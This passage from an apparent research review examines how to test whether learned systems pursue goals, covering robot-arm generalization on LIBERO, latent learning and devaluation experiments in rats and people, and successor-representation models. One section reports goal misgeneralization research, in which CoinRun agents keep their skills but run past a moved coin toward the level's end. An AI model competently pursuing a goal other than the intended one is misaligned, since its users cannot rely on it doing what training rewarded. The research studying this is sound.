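Chen, Hou and colleagues trace the failure to the demonstrations. Each instruction comes with one narrow family of movements, so a model can fit the demonstrations by selecting the movement from the instruction alone. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this. When the researchers increased the data from a quarter of the original set to all of it, success with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the standard test.

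They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement. A program mirrored or shifted a recorded scene, transformed the arm's path to match and kept the result if the robot still completed the task. They also trained on each original demonstration together with its altered version. With the same number of training steps and batch size, π0.5's success rose from 36 to 59 percent with swapped objects, but only from 21 to 28 percent on new tasks.

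Variety alone was not enough. In an early attempt, the program mirrored the Object scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the standard tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. The network could no longer rely on the instruction to choose a movement, and the image didn't show clearly enough which one was needed.

The method also worked on a real robot arm, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 400. The tests placed the object in positions that appeared in none of the training layouts. A model trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. A model trained on four layouts succeeded in 30, and in 35 when its training also paired the matching demonstrations.

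Singh and Kanjilal take this further with RageVLA, a robot model trained on 132,610 simulated trajectories, almost all with the objects and furniture in new positions. The model also receives a list of the objects on the table and their positions, which a separate vision network estimates from the camera image. With swapped objects, RageVLA succeeds in 59 percent of runs on average over the four parts of LIBERO, compared with 21 percent for π0.5 on the leaderboard. When the target is moved 28 cm, RageVLA succeeds in 86.5 percent of runs along the axis described above but only 49.5 percent along the other axis, although a tenth of the runs along that other axis were impossible because the basket was off the table.

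Singh and Kanjilal tested whether the model uses the listed positions by shuffling them among the objects while leaving the camera images correct. Success in the original Object layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent. A remembered movement would have worked in these layouts, so the false positions must have been steering the arm. This moved-target test changes only the model's information about where the target is, and the result rules out replay as the main explanation of the successes.

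However, a short reactive rule that finds the named object in the list and goes to the position beside it is enough to pass. The training layouts were also so varied that a swapped layout is another of the same kind. As with the augmented mazes, much of the flexibility came from the program that arranged the data. RageVLA did worse than π0.5 where that program added no variety. Singh and Kanjilal never varied the objects' colors or textures, and with restyled objects RageVLA succeeded in 45 percent of runs on the Long part, compared with 92 percent for π0.5.

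### A model that reasons before each move

Wider training data can't explain a result from November 2026. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general language and vision model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the standard LIBERO tasks without demonstrations. The model takes camera images, reasons in text and outputs the gripper's next position. During training, it received a reward only when it completed a task. The table compares its results with those of the two other models, averaged over the four parts of LIBERO.

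| Change | π0.5 | RageVLA | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 74% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 93% | 73% |
| Objects restyled | 96% | 72% | 60% |
| Objects swapped | 21% | 59% | 58% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 1% or 26% | 52% | 57% |

π0.5 has two figures for new tasks because of a fault in how many laboratories run the test. Singh and Kanjilal explain that the usual programs take the instruction from the name of the task file, and the name stays the same when the task changes. The model then receives the old instruction and fails for carrying it out. Nobody knows which leaderboard entries this affects. In a re-evaluation that they cite, π0.5 scored 4 percent with the old instruction and 26 percent with the new one, and Chen, Hou and colleagues, who corrected the fault, also got 26 percent on average. Tang and colleagues compare their model's 57 percent with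 the published figure of 0.75 percent, which probably makes its lead look much larger than it is. The fault does not affect the comparison on swapped objects, where the instruction stays the same.

The reasoning model loses about 17 points when objects swap places and about the same when the task changes. π0.5 keeps nearly all of its success when the demonstrated movement still works, but loses most of it when the movement has to change. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may come from the difference between imitating demonstrations and reasoning about the task. Their evidence can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning model also started from different general training and never had a demonstrated movement to copy. With less reasoning per move, its success fell from 74.4 to 21.9 percent, but that test used the unchanged tasks, so it shows only that reasoning helps the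 model do those tasks.

The best-controlled evidence comes from Chen, Hou and colleagues, who changed the data and the pairing but kept the model the same, and it favors broader training. RageVLA combines new data with new inputs, and its tests do not separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues improved π0.5 by changing only how it generates actions, so broader training is not the only remedy. Tang and colleagues' model learned from reward rather than from records, so it is not outcome-conditioned in the sense used here. Its results still show that a system can learn to follow moved targets without practicing on them.

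### Running past the coin

A moved target can also reveal that a system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

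Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They trained the agents by reward alone, with no records to copy and no requested outcome as input, so CoinRun does not show what an outcome-conditioned model would do.

The game agent still provides better evidence of directed behavior than a robot arm that repeats a previously successful movement and closes on air. The game generates new levels, so the agent can't be repeating a stored sequence of jumps. It has to choose different actions in each level, and they lead to the same result. The robot arm that followed a displaced wrong object falls somewhere between the two, because it adjusted its reach, but only near the memorized location.

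Langosco and colleagues turned this contrast into a calculation. They compare how probable a run τ is if the system pursues some goal and if it merely follows some fixed rule of behavior:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × p(R), p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × p(d).

Here R stands for the possible goals and d for the possible rules, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. In a small grid world, the goals were the squares the system might be trying to reach. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system that reliably went to the target's old square was pursuing a goal. For a system that had memorized one path and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The sums quickly become unmanageable in larger worlds, so the researchers could not apply them to CoinRun. The calculation also uses only behavior, so a table listing the right move for every square would count as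 pursuing a goal.

Further changes can narrow down what the agent pursues. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and in all 114 runs that reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. In a maze game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to pursue the color more than the shape.

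As with the robots, a little variety in the target's position during training made a large difference. Agents missed the coin far less often when 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level collected coins anywhere in the level.

The remaining rival explanation is that the CoinRun agent just moves right and reacts to obstacles, without pursuing any destination. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested how often moving right is enough to collect the coin. They wrote a program that ignores the screen and switches at random among three ways of moving right. It picked up a randomly placed coin in 55.5 percent of levels, compared with 59.1 percent for their trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference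 may come just from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind the agent. Since a program that ignores the screen can collect the coin in over half the levels, many levels demand little skill, and getting through them is weaker evidence of a goal than it first appears.

As with the taxis, a better test would use a destination that the agent can reach only by first moving away from it. Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment comes closer. They trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and still found its way to the corner through newly generated mazes. Always moving up and right would soon leave it at a dead end, so it must have learned something about getting through mazes. It could still be following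 a reactive policy with a good rule for each view of the maze, because the experiment doesn't show whether the agent compares routes before it moves.

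## Latent learning and devaluation

An agent that runs to one corner of a maze passes many other places on the way and may learn how to reach them. A tester can find out whether it did by keeping the maze the same and changing what the agent wants. *Latent learning* means learning something that serves no present goal and using it when it becomes useful for a later one, so the test makes a formerly useless place worth reaching. *Devaluation* does the reverse by making the agent stop wanting an outcome it used to work for. The agent gets no further practice on the route in either test, so any change in its first response must come from what it already knows.

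### Food on the eleventh day

In the 1920s, most theories of maze learning relied on stimulus and response. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that their supporters compared the animal to a telephone switchboard, with experience connecting each incoming signal to an outgoing movement. In the common version, food at the end of the run formed these connections, so a rat that found no food should have learned very little.

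Hugh Blodgett tested for latent learning in 1929 by running hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. The rats without food improved little from day to day, but right after they first found it, they made far fewer wrong turns into dead ends.

Tolman and Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with 14 choice points and a group that never found food.

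| Food at the end of the maze | Errors |
|---|---|
| Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never | Fell a little |
| From day 11 | Fell a little until day 11, then dropped overnight to below those of the rats fed every day |

The rats in the last group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not affect their performance until day 12. On that day, after one meal, they did as well as the first group had after eleven. If each meal strengthened the correct turns by a small amount, one meal should have helped them only about as much as it had helped the first group on its second day. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along and that food gave them a reason to use what they knew. Ormrod (2008), who retells the study, writes that on this view reinforcement influences performance rather than learning.

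### What the overnight drop leaves open

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found recurring errors in their accounts of latent learning experiments. The books claim that the experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement, that behaviorists could not explain the results, and that a cognitive map is therefore the only explanation. They also count B. F. Skinner among the theorists who tied learning to stimulus-response connections and reinforcement, which Jensen considers a misreading.

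The rats without food did improve a little, so something else may have rewarded them, such as being lifted out of the maze at the end of a run. Some behaviorists in the 1950s offered an explanation that needs no reward. In their account, a rat gets bored with dead ends, and it also runs the true path more often than any dead end because every completed run follows that path to the end. By day 11 it has a strong tendency to take the true path, and hunger plus a known meal gives it a reason to stop exploring.

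This explanation amounts to a reactive policy, and the 1930 design can't exclude it because the route the rats needed on day 12 was the same one they had been completing for eleven days. A better design puts food and water in different places. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty explore the maze and ignore both. If the experimenter later makes them hungry, they hurry to the food, and if thirsty, to the water. Boredom and frequency would produce the same favorite route in both cases, so the rats must have learned where the food and water were.

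### A predictive map is enough

Even this result doesn't require planning. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced latent learning with a simulated agent that has only a predictive map. For each state s, action a and later state s′, the map stores

M(s, s′, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t × 1(s_{t+1} = s′)],

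which is how often the agent expects to visit s′ after taking a in s. The factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later visits. The agent can fill in this map without any reward, simply by wandering. When rewards R appear, it values an action by

Q(s, a) = Σ_{s′} M(s, s′, a) × R(s′).

In the six-room example, γ is 0.9 and the map is built from the average behavior of the recorded walkers. After a move from S to B, the average walker reaches C one step later and H, with probability one half, one step after that. The entry for H is therefore 0.9² × ½ = 0.405. After a move from S to A, it is 0. If food worth 1 is then placed in H, the two moves have values of 0.405 and 0, so the agent goes to B, even though it has never been rewarded for visiting H and has not searched through any routes.

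The map stores what tended to happen under past behavior, so its usefulness should depend on how the animal explored, and experiments with rats support this. Karn and Munn compared rats that explored until they reached the future food box with rats that explored for the same length of time but left the maze from wherever they were. The first group learned faster once food appeared, and the second still did better than rats that had not explored. In a pool experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, rats that had learned a wrong location for a hidden platform initially took longer to find the right one than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them.

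Menezes and colleagues got the same ordering in a 10-by-10 grid, where exploration that ended at the future goal helped most. However, they gave this condition an advantage by having the agent repeatedly rehearse staying at the goal, to imitate the time rats spend shut in the goal box. The agent got no such rehearsal after free exploration. A rat with a complete map might also know best the parts it had visited most often, or sensibly check the platform's old location first. The simulations therefore show that a predictive map is sufficient for latent learning, but the rats may have had a more complete map.

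### Objects that nobody asked for

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford (2025) ran a latent-learning test on neural networks that receive a requested target. They built mazes out of small rooms with 20 objects scattered through them. In each maze, 15 objects served as targets during training. The agent often passed the other five but was never asked to find them. The five differed from maze to maze, so an agent that had never been asked to find the red sphere in one maze had found it in others and had learned what the request meant.

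One agent learned by imitation and another by reward. The imitation agent is a transformer trained on records of optimal routes through 100 mazes, and it is an outcome-conditioned model in the sense used here. Each record starts with the target and the maze's number, followed by alternating views and moves. The agent sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, while each maze has 25 rooms of nine squares. The reward agent practiced in 3,072 larger mazes, some of which came up far more often than others, and had to find five targets in a row in each episode.

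Both agents also had to predict or reconstruct what they saw, so they could not ignore the objects they passed. The testers then placed the agents at starting points not used in training and asked for either a trained target or one of the five others.

Both agents did much worse on the objects that nobody had requested. In the reward version, this held even in the mazes that the agent had visited most, so a lack of exposure doesn't explain it. The scores on these objects were still well above zero, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes find an object just by exploring. With 20 objects in 25 rooms, an agent that heads for the wrong object will also pass several others. The success rate therefore overstates how well the agents knew the way to these objects.

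A new starting point with a familiar target was much easier. This result is expected if the imitation agent learned a reactive policy, because its training records include routes to each trained target from many starting points, and so contain the right move for most squares along the way. The records have no such examples for an object that was never a target in that maze.

The missing route may still be in the records. If an optimal route to one object runs past a second object, it contains an optimal route to the second, so the agent would not need to stitch together different records. The record only lacks a label marking the second object as the goal, which the relabelling rule of Ghosh and colleagues would supply. Relabelling would probably make the agent better at the task, but it would also spoil the test, since the five objects would then be trained targets like the rest. Lampinen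 and colleagues make the related point that extra training data in general only helps if someone guesses in advance which goals will matter.

### Bringing past episodes back

Lampinen and colleagues then used a program to find relevant episodes from the agent's past before each task and add them to its *context*, the input available to the network while it chooses its moves. They call this *oracle retrieval* because the program always finds something relevant, which a real memory often would not. They trained a new agent with retrieval from the start but did not train it to predict the contents of the retrieved episodes, so retrieval gave it more input but no additional training examples.

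Retrieval significantly improved success on the never-requested objects in both versions of the maze. Longer sequences and larger training batches alone helped little except when the sequences were very short, so the improvement did not come merely from more text. The agents still did far worse on these objects than on trained targets. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because extracting a long series of moves from memory is harder than looking up a single fact. The reward agent had the further handicap of retrieving its own old internal states, which were stored when the network had different parameters and so may have fitted the current network poorly.

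The design of the retrieval program leaves some doubt about how flexible the successes were. For the imitation agent, the program picked episodes from the same maze that contained the requested object, and the team found that these episodes also had to begin at or near the agent's current position. An agent could do well by following the retrieved route until the object came into view and then moving to it, which would be close to replaying a trajectory chosen by the program. A harder test would retrieve episodes that pass the object from another direction, so that the agent had to work out its own route. The need for a nearby start suggests that the agents would have struggled with this test.

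Retrieval also helps only agents that have learned to use it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the reward agent on episodes with a single target each, it still found objects it had been trained to find but failed on the others, even with retrieval. With several targets per episode, the agent benefits from remembering what it saw on the way to the first one, which apparently prepares it to use older episodes too. The reward agent also generalized poorly when it trained on only 100 mazes, although that was enough for the imitation agent to benefit from retrieval.

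### Knowledge in the context and in the weights

When a model fails in a maze, it is hard to tell whether it lacked knowledge or navigated poorly. Lampinen and colleagues separated the two with a simpler task based on secret codes. Each of 4,096 codebooks translates 40 input symbols into output symbols. The training data included the complete definition of every codebook and many examples of encoded text. For some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in those examples, so the model had seen how to translate them but had never had to do it.

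| Test, without retrieval | Result |
|---|---|
| Recite the definition of the codebook | Succeeds |
| Encode new text with practiced symbols, from memory | Succeeds |
| Encode the unpracticed symbols with the definition in the context | Succeeds |
| Encode the unpracticed symbols from memory | Close to zero |

The model can recite the codebook and can apply a codebook in its context, but it can't apply a memorized one to symbols it never practiced. It performs very well on this last test when retrieval puts the definition back into the context.

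The same pattern appeared with reversed facts. A model that has learned "dax are fiercer than fep" should be able to conclude that fep are meeker than dax. Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer on 20,000 such facts and on the reversals of all but 200. Without retrieval, it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, although it had practiced reversal thousands of times and could reverse a fact placed in its context. Retrieval solved this too, but success fell to around 12 percent when the researchers removed the training examples that showed a fact next to its reversal. The corresponding change in the codebook task reduced success with retrieval to around 6 percent.

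A model can also reach the right answer by association. In a third set of tests, which used facts about categories, a model without retrieval handled many missing reversals fairly well as long as similar things had similar properties. If all the other birds have wings, for example, the model can answer correctly without the statement about eagles. When the researchers chose wrong answer options that shared these properties, scores fell and the advantage of retrieval became clearer. They suspect that such associations explain some earlier reports of language models combining facts from separate training documents, though success rates in those reports were usually low.

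This complicates the condition that a subject must have the information it needs. A model may have the information in its weights, be able to repeat it on request, and still be unable to act on it. Testers should therefore follow a failed probe with a second one that includes the relevant record in the context. If the model succeeds, it has the skill to use the information but could not retrieve it from its weights. If it fails again, it probably lacks the skill, which is the capability confound. A success on the second probe should not count as a success on the first, because it shows flexible use of information in the model's context, which does not help a user who supplies no record.

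The difference also depends on what the weights were trained to do. The agent of Menezes and colleagues keeps its predictive map in its weights and shows latent learning without retrieving any episode when it chooses. Its map predicts future places without reference to a goal, while the agents of Lampinen and colleagues learned their moves for one requested target at a time. The comparison is loose because the map agent was confined to a single maze and had 50 trials to learn to use a reward once it appeared, so it did not have to choose correctly the first time. Still, it is a reason not to assume that knowledge stored in weights always fails to support latent learning.

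Evidence from animals with brain damage is also mixed. Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval to *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events, which depends on the hippocampus. A 1968 study found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, but in 1982 one of the two researchers and other colleagues reported latent learning in rats with similar damage. Animals may have more than one way of learning latently.

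### Making the food unwanted

Latent learning shows that an animal can use what it already knows to pursue a new goal. It provides little evidence about what drives a well-practiced action, such as a rat's hundredth press on a lever. The rat may press because it wants the food that follows, or because the sight of the lever now triggers the movement.

Adams and Dickinson separated these explanations in three stages in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, and they also received another food that did not depend on pressing. In the second stage, without access to the lever, some of the rats ate the pellets and were then injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, they ate fewer of the pellets. The other rats also became ill, but not after eating the pellets. Finally, all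 the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less, even though pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. If their pressing had been only a response to the lever, they would have pressed as often as before.

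This conclusion depends on making the final stage a probe trial, in which pressing the lever delivers no food. If pellets had still appeared, each press would have brought something unpleasant, and even a rat acting on pure habit would have learned within a few presses to stop. The rats also had to be made ill away from the lever, because otherwise the lever itself might have become unpleasant. The comparison group, which was also made ill, shows that illness in general did not make rats press less.

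The rat might also press less because the lever reminds it of the pellets, making the whole place less attractive. A version with two actions and two foods tests this explanation. The rat learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then only the first food becomes unwanted. A general dislike of the place would reduce both actions equally, but a rat that knows which action earns which food will press less and keep pulling.

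### Failing to notice a change

The rat also has to know that the outcome has lost its value. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed just as much, unless they had earlier eaten the same pellets while less hungry. Apparently, they had to eat the pellets in that state to learn that the pellets were less attractive.

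Rats that learned to press for a novel food while full likewise did not press more when hungry until they had tasted that food while hungry. This seems to conflict with the behavior of the maze rats, which hurried to the food as soon as they needed it. The likely reason for the difference is that the maze rats had often eaten ordinary food while hungry, so they already knew what it was worth to them.

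An experimenter who skips this step can mistake a lack of information for a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding problem in studies of people. When devaluation is incomplete, participants still like the outcome somewhat and have a good reason to keep working for it, but researchers count their goal-directed actions as habits. Researchers can address this by measuring the devaluation separately, as they do with rats when they check how many pellets the animals will still eat.

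### Long training in rats and people

The same test can give different results at different stages of training. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite Adams (1982) for the finding that rats with enough training keep pressing for a food they no longer want, and Colwill and Triola (2002) as evidence against it. The usual interpretation of Adams's finding is that an action begins as a means to an outcome and, with repetition, becomes a response to the situation.

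The rat result has been hard to replicate in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) still describes the replication as challenging.

People do have habits, despite this finding. Laboratory training is short compared with years of turning the same key in the same door, and people who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention to what they are doing. Still, if behavior in devaluation tests is flexible after long training in one species and rigid in another, there is little reason to expect training to have a fixed effect in neural networks. A tester would have to measure the same model at several stages of training.

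### A desire and a belief

*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behavior, summarizes two criteria that Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 for judging whether an action is goal-directed. The *desire criterion* requires evidence that the agent wants the outcome, and the *belief criterion* requires evidence that it knows how its behavior is related to the outcome.

Devaluation mainly tests desire. If a rat stops pressing a lever once the pellets have lost their appeal, it was pressing at least partly because it wanted them. The result also suggests that the rat associates pressing with pellets, but not that it believes pressing causes them. To establish that belief, the experimenter must weaken the link between pressing and pellets while keeping the pellets as attractive as before.

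These criteria are stricter than the working definition used so far, which requires only that behavior adjusts to reach the same outcome. A rat that got around every obstacle to reach a food it had come to hate would meet the working definition but fail the desire criterion. *GOALIATH* objects that definitions of this kind may add unnecessary theory, and it distinguishes an agent's internal processes from the goals an outside observer attributes to it based on its behavior. The working definition concerns these attributed goals.

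### Devaluing a requested outcome

The devaluation test is hard to apply to an outcome-conditioned model because the user supplies the preference for an outcome. If the user stops requesting G and requests H, the model may well go to H, but only the user's preference has changed. The formula from Bayes' rule also has no term for how good an outcome is. Changing the request is therefore a latent-learning test if nobody has requested H from that starting point before, and an ordinary use of the model otherwise.

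Removing the request is a little closer to a devaluation test. The robot arm that kept reaching for the salad dressing when its instruction was "xxx" resembles the overtrained rat, since it continued after the stated reason for its action was gone. But "xxx" doesn't indicate that nobody wants the dressing. The robot has learned to do something in every scene, and reaching for the dressing may be its best guess.

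A proper devaluation needs a request that the outcome serves as a means, and a model that takes scores provides one. Suppose the records contain many walks from S, some to G and some to H, and each arrival earns one point. The model is in S with a request for one point, and it sometimes moves to A, which leads only to G, and sometimes to B. A tester could then run the following version:

- Add records that begin inside G and show that being there now costs two points. No added record contains a route to G, just as the rats became ill away from the lever.
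- Give a second copy of the model the same kind of records about H.
- Check the devaluation by placing the first copy at the door to G and seeing whether it stays out.
- Return both copies to S, request one point again and count only the first move.

If the first copy uses what it has learned about G, it should stop moving to A, while the second copy should keep moving there. The tester has to stop the run before either copy receives any points. In a Decision Transformer, a loss at G would change the return-to-go and give the model the kind of feedback that the rats never got.

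The four explanations of success make different predictions about this test and about a request for a place that was never a target.

| Explanation | Never-requested place | Outcome that has lost its value |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory replay | No stored route carries that label | Repeats the old route |
| Reactive policy | Depends on how the network extrapolates | Makes the old move |
| Predictive map | Succeeds if past behavior often led there | Changes its first move |
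| Planning | Succeeds | Changes its first move |

Training on the added records does not change the old ones. The walks through A to G are still labeled with one point, so a reactive policy that fits all the data will keep moving to A. A predictive map avoids this problem because it stores the value of each place separately, so when R(G) falls from 1 to −2, the value of moving to A also falls. Neither test can distinguish a predictive map from planning.

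The tester would also have to decide whether to supply the news about G through further training or in the model's context. The results of Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model might fail to use the news after further training but use it when the same records are in its context. Running both versions would show whether a model that keeps moving to A can't connect the two facts at all or only can't do so from its weights. An equivalent test for an instruction-following robot would be to mention that the salad dressing has gone bad, ask for a salad, and watch whether the arm still goes to the bottle.

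Even a clear pass would show only that the model treats G as a way of earning points. The user supplies the request for points, so the test doesn't show whether anything in the model corresponds to wanting them. A system without a request input, such as the CoinRun agent, is more like the rat, because whatever it pursues must be in its weights. A tester could train it to avoid the end wall in a separate, otherwise empty room, then return it to the ordinary levels with learning switched off. If it stopped running to the right, but a copy that had learned to avoid some other object kept running, the wall would have been part of why it ran.

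## Changed dynamics and outcomes that depend on chance

Latent learning and devaluation tests can't distinguish a predictive map from planning, because both kinds of system adapt immediately when a place gains or loses value. The two systems can behave differently when the dynamics change so that a familiar move leads somewhere new.

In the six rooms, a tester can reroute the exit from A so that it opens onto H instead of G. The tester then places the subject in A a few times and lets it use the exit, so that it learns about the change without walking there from S. When the subject next starts in S, it should go to B if asked for G, because S-B-C-G still works, and to A if asked for H, because that way is now shorter. It has never walked from S through A to H, so it has to combine an old fact (S opens onto A) with a new one (A opens onto H).

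The test needs both requests because a subject that has become wary of A will get only the first one right, and a subject drawn back to A after being there recently will get only the second one right.

### Why a stored map goes out of date

Let T be a table with a row for each room s and a column for each room s′. Each entry is the probability that a walker in s goes to s′ next, under past behavior. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps ahead, and so on. Let R list the reward in each room, with γ giving less weight to later rewards, as before. The values of the rooms are then

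V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + …

*Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals could handle several types of reward, gets the predictive map M by taking R out of the sum:

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR.

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the room where the walk starts. The series adds up in the same way as 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x), so

M = (I − γT)^(-1).

Its entries are the expected visits described earlier, counted from each room instead of each move. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits Dayan with rearranging the sum this way.

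To choose between moves, the agent can keep a row for each one. Suppose the agent is the same as in the latent-learning example, with γ at 0.9, but the food is in G. After a move from S to A, the walker reaches G one step later, so the entry for G is 0.9. After a move from S to B, the entries for G and H are both 0.405, because the average walker goes from C to G as often as to H.

| Situation | Value of moving to A | Value of moving to B | First move |
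|---|---|---|---|
| Food in G, old exits | 0.9 | 0.405 | A |
| Food moved to H, old exits | 0 | 0.405 | B |
| Food in G, A leads to H, stored map | 0.9 | 0.405 | A |
| Food in G, A leads to H, map computed again | 0 | 0.405 | B |

When the food moves, only R changes. The agent multiplies its old rows by the new R and makes the right move at once.

When the exit moves, the row for going from S to A still predicts G, because the agent learned that row from walks that began with that move and has made none since the change. The learning rule in *Reward Bases* updates only the row for the state the agent has just left. The agent therefore wrongly goes to A for food in G and takes the long way through B for food in H, so it fails both halves of the test.

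The agent would recover with practice. If each walk corrects half of the error in the row, the value of moving to A falls from 0.9 to 0.45 after one failed walk and to 0.225 after two. The agent then switches to B on its third try, and a tester who scored only later runs would mistake it for a planner.

The inflexibility comes from storing M. An agent that kept T, corrected the row for A and recomputed M would get the last line of the table. An agent with a stored map can still pass this test if it rates each move by the row of the room that the move leads to. This works because the agent has visited A since the change, so A's row is up to date. The agent only has to look one step ahead, so a stricter test would put the change at least two moves beyond the choice, for example at an exit from C.

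### Changed rewards and changed transitions in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared how people respond to changed rewards and changed dynamics. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a simple form of the test. People see two sequences of three items, each followed by a different reward. Then they see each sequence only from the second item onward. In one condition, the two rewards have swapped places. In the other, the third items have swapped places, but each still brings its original reward. In both conditions, the first item that used to be the worse choice is now the better one. People then choose between the two first items, which they have not seen since the change.

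A planner should adjust to both the new rewards and the new order, and an agent that stores only the value of each first item should adjust to neither. A predictive map adjusts to the new rewards but not to the new order. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

That pattern could also arise if people plan but learn about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. A third kind of change can help distinguish these explanations. If every recorded walker who reached C had gone on to G, the map's entry for H after a move from S to B would be zero, and food appearing in H would add nothing to the value of that move. An agent using the map would ignore the food even though no door had changed, while a planner would go and get it, even if it was slow to learn about doors. In 2017 tests, people also had trouble with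 this kind of change, which favored the predictive map.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. Participants moved through an environment of ten places to collect hidden cash. They made 24 runs from one starting place, then nine runs that began farther along and revealed a change. Finally, they made five choices from the original start without feedback. The main analysis covers 130 light drinkers. After a change in transitions, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where the best path had stayed the same. But when a reward appeared in a place they had learned to avoid, they adjusted about as well as to any other new reward.

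An ordinary predictive map doesn't fit this pattern, because it should fail in both cases. Musial and colleagues consider two explanations that do fit, the planner that learns transitions slowly and a predictive map built from random choices, which gives some weight to every path. Participants could have formed such a map in their first four runs, when they had to try each path once. A version of this map described their choices somewhat better than the slow planner (141 against 148 on a measure of fit where lower is better).

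Participants also chose about 47 milliseconds faster after a transition change than after a reward change. Musial and colleagues argue that a planner working through the routes would not speed up after a transition change, but someone who had failed to notice the change would also answer quickly. The researchers thought of the random-choice map only after seeing the data, and they say the data don't settle the matter.

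Failing to adapt to changed transitions is therefore weaker evidence for a predictive map than the mathematics suggests. The tester should also have the subject choose at the place where the transitions changed, because a bad choice there means it hasn't learned about the change yet.

When other participants did the task in a virtual bar and collected drinks instead of cash, both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely more on fixed values and less on a map of the task.

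### Rats, people and algorithms among moving barriers

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Maps in Rats and Humans for Spatial Navigation*, gave nine rats, 18 people and three algorithms the same maze. The rats ran in a real one and the people in virtual reality. The floor was a 10-by-10 grid of sections that the experimenters could remove, leaving gaps that the subjects could not cross. Everyone first learned to find a hidden goal on the complete floor. Then they faced 25 layouts in which gaps blocked the direct route, with ten trials per layout and 45 seconds per trial.

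The three algorithms were a planner that searched a map it had built from experience, a predictive map, and a *model-free* algorithm, which stored only how good each move had proved to be. When a gap cut off its usual route, the model-free algorithm stayed in the same area and often never reached the goal. The predictive map made similar mistakes at first but avoided dead ends after a few trials. The planner generally chose the best routes, but it had to explore each new layout before its map was of much use.

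To compare the subjects with the algorithms, the researchers ran each algorithm along the path that a rat or a person had walked. At every step, they calculated how probable the subject's next move was under that algorithm's values. The predictive map matched best in 70 percent of the human trials and 60 percent of the rat trials. Over all the data, the planner came second and the model-free algorithm last for both species. People's routes also resembled the planner's in the early trials on a new layout.

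Rats and people spent their time in similar parts of the maze, though people took more efficient routes. Both improved over the ten trials, and both sometimes took a nearly perfect route on the first trial.

The subjects discovered the gaps during a run and had ten trials to learn each layout, so these were not probe trials. The experiment measures both how quickly a subject corrects its knowledge and how it uses it. A rat that planned with a map but was slow to correct it might also behave as if it used a predictive map. The planning algorithm reached the goal more often than either species in the first five trials on a layout, which is evidence against the subjects planning as well as the algorithm. The evidence against pure habit is stronger, because the model-free algorithm fitted the behavior worst by a wide margin.

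### How to show a model the change

A rat can learn about the new exit by walking through it, but a model with fixed weights can detect a change only from its context. The network of Emmons and colleagues receives only the current state and the request, so the test would be unfair unless the view from S shows where A leads.

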